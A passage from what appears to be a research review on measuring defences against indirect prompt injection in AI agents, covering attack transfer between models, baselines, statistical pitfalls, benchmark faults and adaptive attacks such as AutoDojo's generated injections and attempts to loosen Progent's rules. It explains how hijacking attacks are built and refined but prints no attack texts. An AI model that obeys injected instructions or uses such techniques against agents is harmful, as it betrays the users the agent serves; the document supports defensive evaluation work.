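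The paragraph could do harm in medicine and document processing, where later text often contradicts and replaces earlier text for good reasons, as in a corrected laboratory result or a contract amendment. In a small check on ordinary requests, the judge model rated 22 of 30 replies helpful without the paragraph and 23 of 30 with it. This suggests that the paragraph doesn't cause more refusals, but the check covered only ten topics and can't show what happens to genuine corrections.

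### From one model to another

Jain and colleagues also replayed 62 successful attack sequences three times on each of the three larger models. The sequences succeeded in 67.2% of replays on the model they had first beaten and in 11.8% on the other two. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, but those developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only six of 114. A defence may therefore look strong only because it was tested against attacks collected from a weaker model.

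Results were similarly mixed in other contests. A talk on one of them, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reported that 15% to 50% of attacks carried over, depending on the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) released 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models it tested.

Differences between settings can also disappear with newer models. GPT-4o was especially vulnerable in AgentDojo's Slack setting. With DeepSeek Flash, however, *GRAD* (2026) recorded one success in 20 attacks on Slack and none in 50 across the bank, travel and office settings. These are too few successes to rank the settings by vulnerability.

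Limits on what an agent can do seem to carry over between models better than changes to its prompt. *Kairos*, which enforces such limits from outside the agent, cut attack success from 47.0% to 2.7% on its main agent, from 28.3% to 1.3% on Qwen3.6-35B and from 32.3% to 2.4% on Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4.1 still did the checking in the Qwen and Llama tests, so the part of the defence that needs judgment did not change with the agent. The attacks that still succeeded were on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document, so attacks may succeed more often than average in invoice processing.

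### Medicine, finance and documents in one test

No published study appears to have tested the same defences on agents in medicine, finance and document processing. Pai lists medicine among the areas left untested. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) used the same procedure in several customer-service settings and found that attacks for profit succeeded about 56% of the time on airline support, 28 to 54 percentage points more than in the other settings. Success rates may therefore differ widely between lines of work, at least when the attacker is a dishonest customer.

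*Know Thy Enemy* (2026) reports how the same defences handle harmful requests about finance, health and law, but it doesn't test agents working in those fields. On Llama-3-8B, PromptArmor raised the share of requests resisted from 50.0% to 70.0% for health and from 46.7% to 53.3% for finance, but lowered it from 53.3% to 46.7% for law. The percentages are consistent with 30 requests per topic, so the changes for finance and law would be two requests each.

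A defence may also harm ordinary work more in some sectors than in others. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) points out that the training data for these defences cover few topics, and argues that a trained model may reason worse in unfamiliar fields such as medicine. Consistent with this, Meta-SecAlign did not reduce task completion on AgentDojo, but in Sakib and colleagues' test it lowered accuracy on unattacked medical questions by about 20 percentage points. The two tests used models of different sizes, so the field may not be the only cause of the difference.

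Much of what a proper comparison between sectors would need already exists. DTap has simulated services for both finance and medicine, and Geng and colleagues give every dataset the same four kinds of attacker goal in equal shares. The harder part is defining success in a way that works for both payments and diagnoses.

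## What does a comparison with an unprotected agent show?

Almost every result so far comes from running the same agent with and without a defence. If p₀ is the attack success rate without the defence and p₁ the rate with it, the benefit is p₀ − p₁. This difference measures the effect of adding one complete defence to one model, using one set of attacks and tasks and one scoring rule. Another model or set of attacks may give a different result.

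The comparison also can't show how much each part of a defence contributes. The detector in *GRAD* scores each action before the agent carries it out, and when it blocks one, the agent gets up to two chances to choose another. The number of tasks the agent completes therefore depends on both the detector's accuracy and these extra chances.

### Why testers need the unprotected run

A low attack success rate proves little by itself, because the attacks may also fail against an unprotected agent. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, ran 40 attacks from AgentDojo's office suite on GPT-5.6-Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, with no defence and with each of four defences. No attack succeeded in any of the five set-ups. Without the unprotected run, a tester could have wrongly credited the defences with stopping every attack.

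A high rate is just as hard to interpret without a baseline. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind FinHarness) tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to give some sources of instructions priority over others. A standard injection scored 0.68 on one set of tasks and 0.75 on another, where 1 means the model did everything the attacker asked. The paper concludes that the training doesn't work. The trained model was clearly still vulnerable, but the paper didn't test a version without the training, so we can't tell from these scores how much the training helped, if at all.

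### Points and percentages

A defence that cuts attack success from 40% to 10% and one that cuts it from 4% to 1% both reduce successful attacks by 75%. In 1,000 attacked tasks, however, the first prevents 300 hijackings and the second prevents 30. If p₀ is the attack success rate without the defence and p₁ is the rate with it, the absolute reduction is p₀ − p₁, in percentage points, and the relative reduction is (p₀ − p₁) / p₀.

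A relative reduction is easier to apply to a new setting if the defence stops a roughly constant share of attacks. Operators should weigh the absolute reduction against the number of legitimate tasks lost, because a defence that loses nine legitimate tasks in 100 does so whether it prevents 30 hijackings or three.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* tests the Sanitizer, a defence in which a second model rewrites each tool result to remove suspected injections before the agent reads it. On InjecAgent, the Sanitizer cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 8.3% to 0.3%. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks to which the team added attacks, it cut the rate from 56.1% to zero. The relative reductions are nearly the same (96% and 100%), but the absolute reduction is seven times as large on τ-bench.

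Relative reductions are also unreliable when few attacks succeed. A fall from four successes in 100 attacks to one in 100 could easily be chance, yet it is the same 75% reduction as a fall from 400 in 1,000 to 100 in 1,000. Reporting the counts along with the percentages avoids this problem.

### When attacks hardly ever succeed

A floor effect occurs when so few attacks succeed against the unprotected agent that no defence can show a benefit. *GRAD* reports one in AgentDojo. Only one of 70 attacks on an unprotected DeepSeek Flash agent succeeded, although all 70 attack texts reached the model. The team then adapted AgentDojo's best attack wording, which had succeeded 47.7% of the time on GPT-4o in 2024, but the adapted version failed in all 94 runs.

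Even zero successes in 70 attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)⁷⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 4.2%. With the one success that the team observed, the upper limit is about 6.6%. But the attacks weren't fully independent, because the 70 runs covered only 35 tasks. If both attacks on a task always had the same outcome, the limit for zero successes would be about 8%.

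The unprotected agent has to fall for at least six attacks before even a perfect defence can reach the usual 0.05 significance threshold. If a defence has no effect but outcomes vary at random between runs, a case that changes is equally likely to change in either direction. Five changes out of five in the defence's favour would then give a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.063, and six out of six would give 0.031. If 35% of attacks succeed against the unprotected agent, about 18 attacks should be enough to produce six successes. If only one in 70 succeeds, it would take about 420.

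Even when an unprotected agent resists every attack, comparing it with a protected one can show whether the defence interferes with the agent's tasks. On Chang and colleagues' 40 original cases, the unprotected GPT-5.6-Luna resisted every attack and completed every task, so a defence could at best match those results.

Testers can run the unprotected agent first and look for stronger attacks if too few succeed. But keeping only the attacks that worked can make a useless defence look effective. Suppose that each of 100 attacks has a 30% chance of success on every run. The tester keeps the 30 or so that succeeded and runs them again with a useless defence. About nine succeed, so the success rate seems to have fallen from 100% to 30%. Running the unprotected agent again on the selected attacks would reveal the error, because its rate would also fall to about 30%.

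### A baseline that changes with the attacks

Chang and colleagues classify injections by nine properties, such as whether the text is hidden from the user, whether the attacker has split it across several sources and whether it tries to change the agent's memory. They had a model rewrite the 40 AgentDojo cases so that each attack took effect only under a stated condition, concerned the same subject as the user's task, and changed the content of an action or answer without adding a new action. For example, an attack can change the content of an answer by making the agent report a lower invoice total.

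Attacks on all three unprotected models succeeded more often in the new cases. The table also gives the results for PromptArmor.

| Model | Original cases, no defence | New cases, no defence | New cases, PromptArmor | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 45.0% | 12.5% | 32.5 points | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 20.0 points | 80% |
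| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0% | 17.5% | 7.5% | 10.0 points | 57% |

GPT-4o mini looked safer than Llama on the original cases but was almost twice as vulnerable on the new ones. PromptArmor reduced vulnerability most on GPT-4o mini in absolute terms and most on Llama in relative terms.

The defences also differed on the new cases. On GPT-5.6-Luna, one attack succeeded with CaMeL, seven with no defence and eight with MELON. As many attacks succeeded with a text classifier as with PromptArmor, but the agent completed 90% of tasks under attack with PromptArmor, 40% with the classifier and 27.5% with CaMeL.

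These results come from a single run of 40 cases for each set-up, so small differences mean little. The rewriting could also change the user's task and the test for success, and the team doesn't claim that the three properties alone caused the increase. However, the 45% doesn't come from selecting successful attacks, because the team chose the new cases only by checking that they had the requested properties.

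The attack success rate against an unprotected agent depends on both the model and the set of attacks, so it can't serve as a general measure of the model's vulnerability. Adding more attacks of the same kind doesn't solve this. LLMail-Inject has 208,095 distinct attack texts, but the attacker's goals come from only four scenarios. Chang and colleagues checked which properties occur together in the same attack across nine benchmarks. Of 144 possible pairs of properties, 19 (13%) appeared in none of the benchmarks. Among the 36 pairs that combine two of the less common properties, 15 (42%) were missing. Testers can address this by reporting results separately for each type of attack and stating which types they left out.

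### Baselines that are too weak

A poor starting point makes any improvement look large. Kearns's redesigned medical application, for instance, looks better partly because it is compared with a version that gave one agent access to every tool.

The same problem can hide a loss of quality caused by a defence. Jia and colleagues examined how StruQ and SecAlign tested whether their defence training made a model's answers worse. A judge model compared each model's answers with those of davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The trained and untrained models beat it about equally often, so the papers concluded that the training had preserved quality. But two models can both beat a weak opponent most of the time and still differ considerably in quality.

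Jia and colleagues compared the trained models directly with the untrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If the training had done no harm, each trained model should have won about half of its comparisons. The researchers also used tasks with known answers, which can be scored without comparing two models.

| Model | Wins against the untrained model | Score on seven language tasks | Score on exam questions |
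|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| StruQ | 21.6% | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| SecAlign | 36.4% | 0.48 | 0.34 |

StruQ and SecAlign both noticeably reduced performance. StruQ won fewer comparisons, but SecAlign scored lower on the tasks with known answers, so which did more damage depends on the measure. A tester should therefore use both kinds of measure, and run the comparisons against the same model without the defence.

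Copying a baseline from another paper is also risky. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports a 57.7% attack success rate for unprotected GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the same figure as in the original AgentDojo paper, where it is probably a misprint for 47.7%. The results for sandwiching also match those from 2024, so the team may have copied both. If so, the comparison overstates the benefit of every defence by ten percentage points. Sandwiching, for example, would appear to cut the rate by 29.9 points instead of 19.9. The team also took the results for MELON, PromptArmor and CaMeL from those defences' own papers, because it couldn't fully reproduce them. Differences between these defences may therefore partly reflect how each team ran its tests.

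### Controls for extra model calls

Many defences add a second model that rewrites, summarises or checks text. This extra processing might help the agent for reasons unrelated to security. When there was no attack, the Sanitizer raised the share of τ-bench tasks completed from 51.7% to 59.1%. There was no injected text to remove, so the gain must have another cause. Perhaps the agent works better with shorter tool results, since the Sanitizer roughly halved the number of input tokens on AgentDojo.

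A matched control would make the same calls to the same model but ask it to do something neutral, such as shorten the text, without looking for attacks. The difference in results between the control and the defence would then measure the benefit of the security instructions. The unprotected agent can't provide this comparison because it lacks both the extra model calls and the security instructions. Pai's paraphrasing defence has the same problem, because a second model did the rewriting and might have recognised the injected passages.

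For a defence that blocks actions, a suitable control blocks the same share of runs at random. *GRAD* compares its detector with a monitor, a language model that reads the task history and looks for harmful intent. In one batch of tests with DeepSeek Flash, attacks succeeded in seven of 20 runs without a defence and in none with either defence. But across 40 runs, 20 of which contained no attack, the monitor intervened in 31 and GRAD's detector in ten. If every block stopped the attack, random blocking would let through only one or two of the seven successful attacks at the monitor's rate, and about five at the detector's. The absence of successful attacks is therefore much better evidence that GRAD's detector can tell attacks from ordinary work than that the monitor can.

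*GRAD* also includes a well-designed control for one of its ideas. The detector connects related steps of a task in a graph, such as writing a note to memory and later reading it back. The paper measures performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

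| Version of the detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| No connections between steps | 0.898 |
| Random connections, matched in number and type | 0.959 |
| Connections chosen by the detector's rules | 0.970 |

The chosen connections raised the AUC by 0.072 compared with no connections, but by only 0.011 compared with random ones (95% interval −0.003 to 0.026). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having connections at all, rather than from which steps they join. Without the random connections as a matched control, the team could have credited the whole gain to its rules.

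### A cheap rival

A new defence should also beat a simple one. The Sanitizer uses one standard prompt and requires no changes to the agent's design, and it stopped every attack on AgentDojo. The agent completed 74.1% of tasks without an attack and 69.2% under attack. CaMeL also reduced successful attacks to zero, but it needs its own interpreter and security rules, and its published completion rates are lower, at 53.6% without an attack and 54.5% under attack. These tests don't justify CaMeL's extra complexity, though it may still be the safer choice against other attacks.

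Detectors should also be compared with simple baselines. In *GRAD*, a score based only on the length of the task record reached an AUC of 0.777, which means that attacks in the test set tended to differ in length from harmless cases. A new detector should have to beat this length-based score, not just random guessing.

Even an advantage over another good detector may disappear on new cases. On the original test, GRAD's detector had an AUC of 0.970, compared with 0.917 for one that read the steps in order without a graph. The team froze both detectors and tested them on 47 new groups of cases. Their AUCs fell to 0.615 and 0.675, which put the graph detector slightly behind. A language model had written the new cases, and no agent had carried them out, but the original advantage clearly depended on the original test set.

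### Runs that aren't independent

Testers often create many cases by applying several attacks to each task. If one attack succeeds on a task, the others probably have a better chance as well, because the task gives the agent the same tools and the same reasons to act. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two attacks on the same task. A test with k tasks and m attacks on each is then worth about

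km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With 20 tasks, eight attacks on each and a correlation of 0.5, the 160 runs are worth 160 / 4.5, or about 36. For a success rate near 50%, the margin of error grows from about ±8 percentage points to about ±16.

Adding more attacks on the same tasks hardly helps. In this example, even an unlimited number of attacks on each task would give only as much information as 40 independent runs. Doubling the number of tasks would double the information from the test. The true correlation is rarely known, but a tester who resamples whole tasks when calculating a margin of error doesn't need to guess it. *GRAD* does this for one of its comparisons, where 232 cases come from 58 groups.

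Its tests with running agents have very few groups. Each set of 20 attacked runs consists of four types of attack, each repeated five times. In one set, all four successful attacks were of the same type, which involved shopping. If the types are the independent units, even a defence that helped against all four types would give a result with a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. Twenty runs of this kind therefore can't provide strong evidence that a defence works on other types of attack.

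### Paired tests and repeated runs

A tester normally runs the same cases with and without a defence, so the analysis should compare the two outcomes for each case. McNemar's test does this by counting only the cases whose outcome changed and applying the coin-toss reasoning above to them.

When GLM-5.3-Flash was the agent in *GRAD*, attacks succeeded in six of 20 runs without a defence and in two with the graph detector. All six of the original attacks failed when the detector was running, but two that had failed without it succeeded. McNemar's test gives p = 0.29, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. With DeepSeek Flash, seven attacks stopped succeeding and no new ones succeeded, which gives p = 0.016. Both p-values treat the repeats as independent, so they probably overstate the evidence.

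Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in the agent's behaviour. Between two batches of the GLM tests, the success rate of attacks against the monitor fell from 15% to zero, although nobody had changed the monitor. A tester who ran the unprotected agent in the first batch and a new defence in the second might have attributed a drop of that size to the defence. A tester therefore needs to run each case several times with the defence and several times without it, in the same batch, and compare the average outcomes for that case.

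### Baselines that go out of date

Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so an unprotected agent's score can change over time. Three teams ran an unprotected GPT-4o on AgentDojo without attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that it completed 69.0% of tasks, Ji and colleagues later found 80.4%, and *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports 83.0%. Changes to the benchmark may explain part of the increase. With the Sanitizer, GPT-4o completed 74.1%, so the defence appears to help ordinary work when compared with the oldest baseline, which is five points lower, but to harm it when compared with the newest, which is nine points higher.

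Attacks also seem to go out of date. The success rate fell from 47.7% on GPT-4o to zero in 94 runs on DeepSeek Flash. Testers should record the exact model version and run dates, and rerun the baseline whenever they change the model.

### Faults in the benchmarks

A careful comparison can still mislead if the benchmark is faulty. ASB counts any call to the attacker's tool as a successful attack. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections*, it also adds that tool to the agent's selection for each step, even when the agent didn't choose it. The paper reports that removing this forced step, while leaving the attacker's tools available, cut attack success on an unprotected GPT-4o from 73.6% to 9.3%.

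On the uncorrected version, the best defence the team tested still allowed 16.3% of attacks to succeed. Correcting the benchmark therefore reduced the attack success rate more than any of the defences did. Other results from ASB may have the same problem. Ji and colleagues found that Meta SecAlign cut attack success on the benchmark from 60.6% to 17.5%, but many of the original successes may have involved tools that the agent never selected.

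ASB is also a poor measure of task completion. It checks whether the agent called the expected tools, not whether it called them in a sensible order or used the results. When there is no attack, an agent can get a perfect score just by calling every available tool.

AgentDojo has less serious faults. In some cases, the injected text replaces information that the agent needs, such as the items and amounts on a bill, so no agent could complete the task even if it ignored the attack. Some checks are also too strict. In one task, the agent has to send a summary to a colleague, and the check requires exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox, so an agent that sends the right summary and one extra message fails.

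Of these two faults, missing information lowers the completion rate with and without a defence, while the strict check mainly penalises runs in which an attack has some extra effect. The strict check therefore probably exaggerates how much a defence helps the agent complete tasks. After the team corrected both faults, an unprotected GPT-4o completed 72.2% of tasks under attack, up from 60.9%. The paper describes this 11.3-point rise as an improvement of more than 18%, which is the relative change.

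The team recommends a corrected version of AgentDojo and advises against using ASB or InjecAgent. Geng and colleagues similarly conclude that most existing benchmarks lack features needed to test defences comprehensively. The team's criticisms of ASB and AgentDojo are specific enough for others to check, but the team is also promoting its own defence and overstates the results. The paper's abstract claims perfect security on all four benchmarks, although 16.3% of attacks on ASB succeeded.

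The paper's explanation for the lost tasks is also doubtful. The team found nine AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed less often with the Sanitizer, and attributed seven of these declines to the agent's own mistakes. If those mistakes were random, the agent should have completed some other tasks more often with the Sanitizer. But average completion fell by 8.9 percentage points, equivalent to nearly nine of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, so other tasks can have improved only a little. The Sanitizer may have caused some of the mistakes by changing the text that the agent read.

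A further problem in testing detectors is that one with a good AUC can still be unusable. AUC measures how well a detector ranks inputs by risk, but an operator has to choose a threshold at which to block them. Jia and colleagues found that PromptGuard, an earlier version of PromptGuard 2, had an AUC of 0.92 on one benchmark and still flagged 89% of harmless inputs. Another detector had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on exam questions but missed 69% of attacks. A threshold may also fail on new data. On one dataset in *GRAD*, the team's thresholds gave false alarms on 0.4% of harmless cases during development and 58.0% in the final test.

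### What a sound comparison reports

- The model version, the dates of the runs, and the number of attacks that reached the agent
- The number of successful attacks with and without the defence, and both the absolute and the relative reduction
- Task completion with and without an attack, for the protected and the unprotected agent
- Results for each type of attack, including new attacks that nobody selected for their success
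- The number of separate tasks and of repeats, with a paired analysis and margins of error based on whole tasks
- A control with the same extra model calls, and at least one cheap rival defence
- The false positive rate at a threshold that the tester fixed before the final test

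## Do the gains last when the attacker adapts to the defence?

Most of the attacks in the tests so far were static, meaning they were written in advance and run unchanged against each defence. A real attacker can see whether an attempt worked and revise it. An adaptive test lets the attacker change the attack text in response to the defence or to the agent's answers.

### What a fixed set of attacks can show

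A static test can find at most the success rate of the best attack in a fixed set. An attacker can use that attack or any outside the set, so the attacker's best success rate against the protected agent is at least as high. A static result is therefore a lower bound on the risk from a capable attacker, and a zero means only that no attack in the set worked. Real attacks may succeed less often on average than the static result, because many real attackers are careless. For example, most of the real résumé injections that Akdemir and Levy found were of a type that did poorly in their tests.

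Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, got past all eight defences they tested, with attack success rates above 50%. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Both teams tested defences that change the prompt, detect attacks or retrain the model, but not defences that limit what an agent may do.

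A model's resistance to existing attacks can be just as misleading. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office setting, and tested them on held-out tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings. The model is long out of date, but it had seemed unusually resistant when the testing began.

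### What an adaptive test has to specify

A report that a defence survived an adaptive attack means little unless it describes the attacker, starting with what the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can see inside the model, those who see its output and the probabilities behind it, and those who see only the output. An attacker may also know which defence is running, or have to guess.

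The number of tries and the computing power an attacker gets can also change the results a good deal. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if a day's work on a cluster of processors can beat it, so they put no tight limit on the attacker and test whether a defence can be broken at all. *AutoDojo*, by Ma, Li and colleagues (2026, a different team from the one behind ARGUS), instead tests how easily an attacker with a small budget can break a defence. Two rival attack methods in that study did better against nearly every defence when they had their full published budgets.

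The last item is the stopping rule. A tester might stop at the first success and count the defence as having failed that case, which measures the chance that the attacker gets through at least once. Or the tester might pick the best attack after a fixed number of rounds and run it on new tasks, as CAISI did, which measures how reliable the finished attack is. Testers should choose the rule in advance, because a team testing its own defence has a reason to give up early.

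*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the attacker knows the defence's rules. It also recommends that testers report how often the defence asks a person to approve an action, since an attacker can try to deceive that person too.

### How repeated tries add up

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

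1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An attack that works 5% of the time would then have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 tries. Repetition also shrinks the benefit of a defence. Suppose a defence cuts the success rate of a single try from 30% to 3%, a 90% relative reduction. Over 25 tries, the attacker is almost certain to succeed at least once without the defence and has a 53% chance with it, so the relative reduction is only 47%.

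Real attempts aren't independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's published figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, which can be compared with the formula's results.

| Tries | Expected if tries were independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The formula's estimate is nearly right for ten tries but far too high for 100, probably because the attack works more easily in some cases than in others. It succeeds quickly in some and has little or no chance in those that remain, so further tries add less and less. For a given average success rate on the first try, differences between cases can only lower the success rate over repeated tries.

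CAISI found the same pattern when it tried attacks for five harmful goals 25 times each. Repeated tries raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every try had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. One simple explanation for both numbers is that the attack worked about 71% of the time in four fifths of the cases and never in the rest. If so, two or three tries would have achieved most of the increase. But these tries repeated the same attack. An attacker who learns from each failure can improve the odds on the next try, so later tries could add more than they did here.

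It is hard to draw conclusions from a single successful attack when a model has been attacked thousands of times. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. That is an average of about 19,000 attempts per model, so even a model that failed on only one attempt in 5,000 would have a 98% chance of failing at least once. The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, which is a more useful result.

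### Attacks generated for each defence

AutoDojo automates an adaptive attacker. It starts with existing attacks on AgentDojo tasks and records how often each one works against the protected agent. A language model uses this record to suggest why the attempts failed and write a new attack, which AutoDojo tests. After six rounds, it keeps the best new attack. The attacker doesn't know which defence is running or what the user asked for, and learns only how many times each attack succeeded. A thief could realistically get this feedback by counting the payments that arrive.

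One of the models tested was DeepSeek V4 Pro, defended by PIGuard, a detector that deletes any sentence it classifies as an injection. Without a defence, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases. PIGuard reduced that to zero, but it also deleted text that the agent needed. When there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5% (51 of 57) to 54.4% (31 of 57). With PIGuard in place, the generated attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of cases overall and 13.2% in the simulated bank, both higher than the standard attack's success rate without a defence.

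PIGuard may still be useful, because the fair comparison is with generated attacks on an unprotected agent. These are the results for the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Defence | How it works | Standard attack | Generated attacks | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 22.6% | 16.5% | 89.5% |
| Reminder | Warning before each tool result | 4.9% | 5.9% | 89.5% |
| Spotlighting | Markers around tool results | 13.9% | 13.4% | 75.4% |
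| PromptGuard 2 | Detector | 21.3% | 16.5% | 89.5% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0.0% | 10.5% | 45.6% |
| ProtectAI | Detector | 4.6% | 7.2% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Trained model removes injections | 2.3% | 14.7% | 91.2% |
| Progent | Rules for tool calls | 2.8% | 4.6% | 78.9% |
| DRIFT | Planned steps and a model that checks for conflicts | 1.3% | 2.8% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Fixed program and data-flow rules | 0.8% | 0.5% | 38.6% |
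| ROPE | Blocks sensitive values from untrusted text | 1.5% | 1.5% | 73.7% |

In the static test, DataFilter stops about 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, without reducing the number of completed tasks, but it stops only about 11% of generated attacks. PIGuard stops all of the static attacks but only about a third of the generated ones. The four defences that limit the agent's actions remain much more effective against generated attacks, although DRIFT and CaMeL prevent the agent from completing many legitimate tasks. The plain reminder also works surprisingly well on this model, but on GPT-4o-mini generated attacks got past it 40.4% of the time.

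In several rows the generated attacks did worse than the standard one. Ma and colleagues explain that AutoDojo had to return a new text and couldn't fall back on an existing attack. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher figure in each row is a lower bound on what that attacker could achieve. The figures for Progent and DRIFT may be especially low, because the team developed the attacks against versions with a cheaper helper model than the one in the final test.

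The results come from single runs without margins of error, and some members of the team also helped to develop PIGuard, DRIFT and ROPE. The large differences are still convincing, and favouritism can't explain PIGuard's poor results.

Extra rounds helped the attacker only moderately. Against GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Giving the attacker PIGuard's internal scores and the reason each attempt had failed lowered the rate from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacking model then optimised its texts for getting past the detector, and they became worse at controlling the agent. An attacker can ignore extra information, so the drop reflects a poor search rather than a stronger defence. An adaptive test can therefore fail to break a defence because the attacker is weak.

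### Why loosely specified tasks are easier to hijack

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much the user left to outside text. Some requests specify everything, such as changing an address to one given in the message. Others name the action but leave a detail open, such as paying a bill whose amount is in a file. A few leave the action itself open, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. The attack success rates on GPT-4o-mini were as follows.

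| What the user leaves open | User tasks | Standard attack, no defence | Generated attacks, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 43.3% | 17.3% |
| A detail | 36 | 63.9% | 31.1% |
| The action | 4 | 87.5% | 54.2% |

When the user asks the agent to do whatever a document requires, a harmful request in that document doesn't conflict with the task. The request also doesn't need to be worded as an order to the model, so a detector trained to recognise such orders is less likely to catch it. Attacks are harder when the user fully specifies the task, because any extra request falls outside it.

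Only four tasks leave the action open, and three of them are in the Slack setting, which was already the easiest to attack. Most of the fully specified tasks are in the travel setting, so some of the gap may come from the setting. AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, has 12 tasks that leave the action open. On GPT-4o-mini without a defence, the standard attack succeeded in 23.6% of cases when the user left nothing open, 58.0% when a detail was open and 73.7% when the action was open. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, it succeeded more often when a detail was open (68.3%) than when the action was open (57.0%), and one of AgentDyn's three settings showed no clear pattern. There is good evidence that full specification protects an agent, but weaker evidence that leaving the action open is worse than leaving a detail open.

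Limiting actions made attacks succeed less often but did not stop them all. In the study's main analysis of three models, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate at or below 11% in every category. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, however, generated attacks beat Progent in five of the 24 cases where the action was open (20.8%).

### An adaptive attack on Progent

A rule that blocks a tool call doesn't depend on recognising hostile text, so rewording the attack shouldn't be enough to get past it. The attacker has to reach the goal through permitted calls or get the rules loosened. Narisetty and colleagues tried to loosen Progent's rules with text aimed at the language model that updates them.

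They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to act as the agent and to write the rules. They ran the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings against every attacker goal, and repeated the whole test three times. Task completion in this table was measured during attacks.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed: no defence | Progent, standard attack |
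|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office suite | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The adaptive attack did no better on average than the standard one. However, Progent reduced task completion to 27.1% under the standard attack and 25.8% under the adaptive one, and the protected agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

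Narisetty and colleagues warn that a weak attack could explain the result just as well as a strong defence. The attack text had to get the rule-writing model to allow a harmful call and get the agent to make it, and wording suited to the rule-writing model may have been less effective on the agent. The same thing seems to have happened when AutoDojo's attacker learned more about PIGuard. Running the adaptive attack on the unprotected agent would have helped settle the question, but the study didn't do this. If the attack had succeeded much less than 25.8% of the time there, the 2.6% would be weak evidence of how well Progent works.

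Including the office suite, which shows a floor effect, lowers every average by a third. In the bank, the rise from 1.9% to 3.7% is a difference of about one attack out of 72. The small variation between the three runs shows that the result is repeatable on these tasks, but not that it would hold on others. The study comes from a security company that is building products on this kind of defence, and it hasn't been peer reviewed.

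AutoDojo provides part of the missing comparison. On GPT-4o-mini, generated attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence and 7.7% with Progent, so Progent's rules stopped most of the attacks that worked on the undefended agent. But on AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 46.7% to 6.7%. Neither study tested an attacker who deliberately used only permitted tools.

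### A medical defence against an attacker who rewrites

Sakib and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on clinical decisions instead of tool calls. Their defence, which checks the judgments in a patient's record against the findings, had cut the success rate of fixed attacks to between 4% and 7%. They then tested it against two harder kinds of attacker, using 100 exam questions and Qwen3.8-27B.

The first attacker knew how the defence worked and wrote three attacks, each aimed at a different step. These succeeded in 19% to 52% of cases without the defence and 3% to 14% with it. The most effective attack targeted the step that decides whether a record needs checking.

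The second attacker didn't know about the defence but saw the system's answer after each attempt and could rewrite the text up to five times. An attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. The next table compares this attacker's results with those of the same starting attacks left unchanged, which the team had run on all 591 questions.

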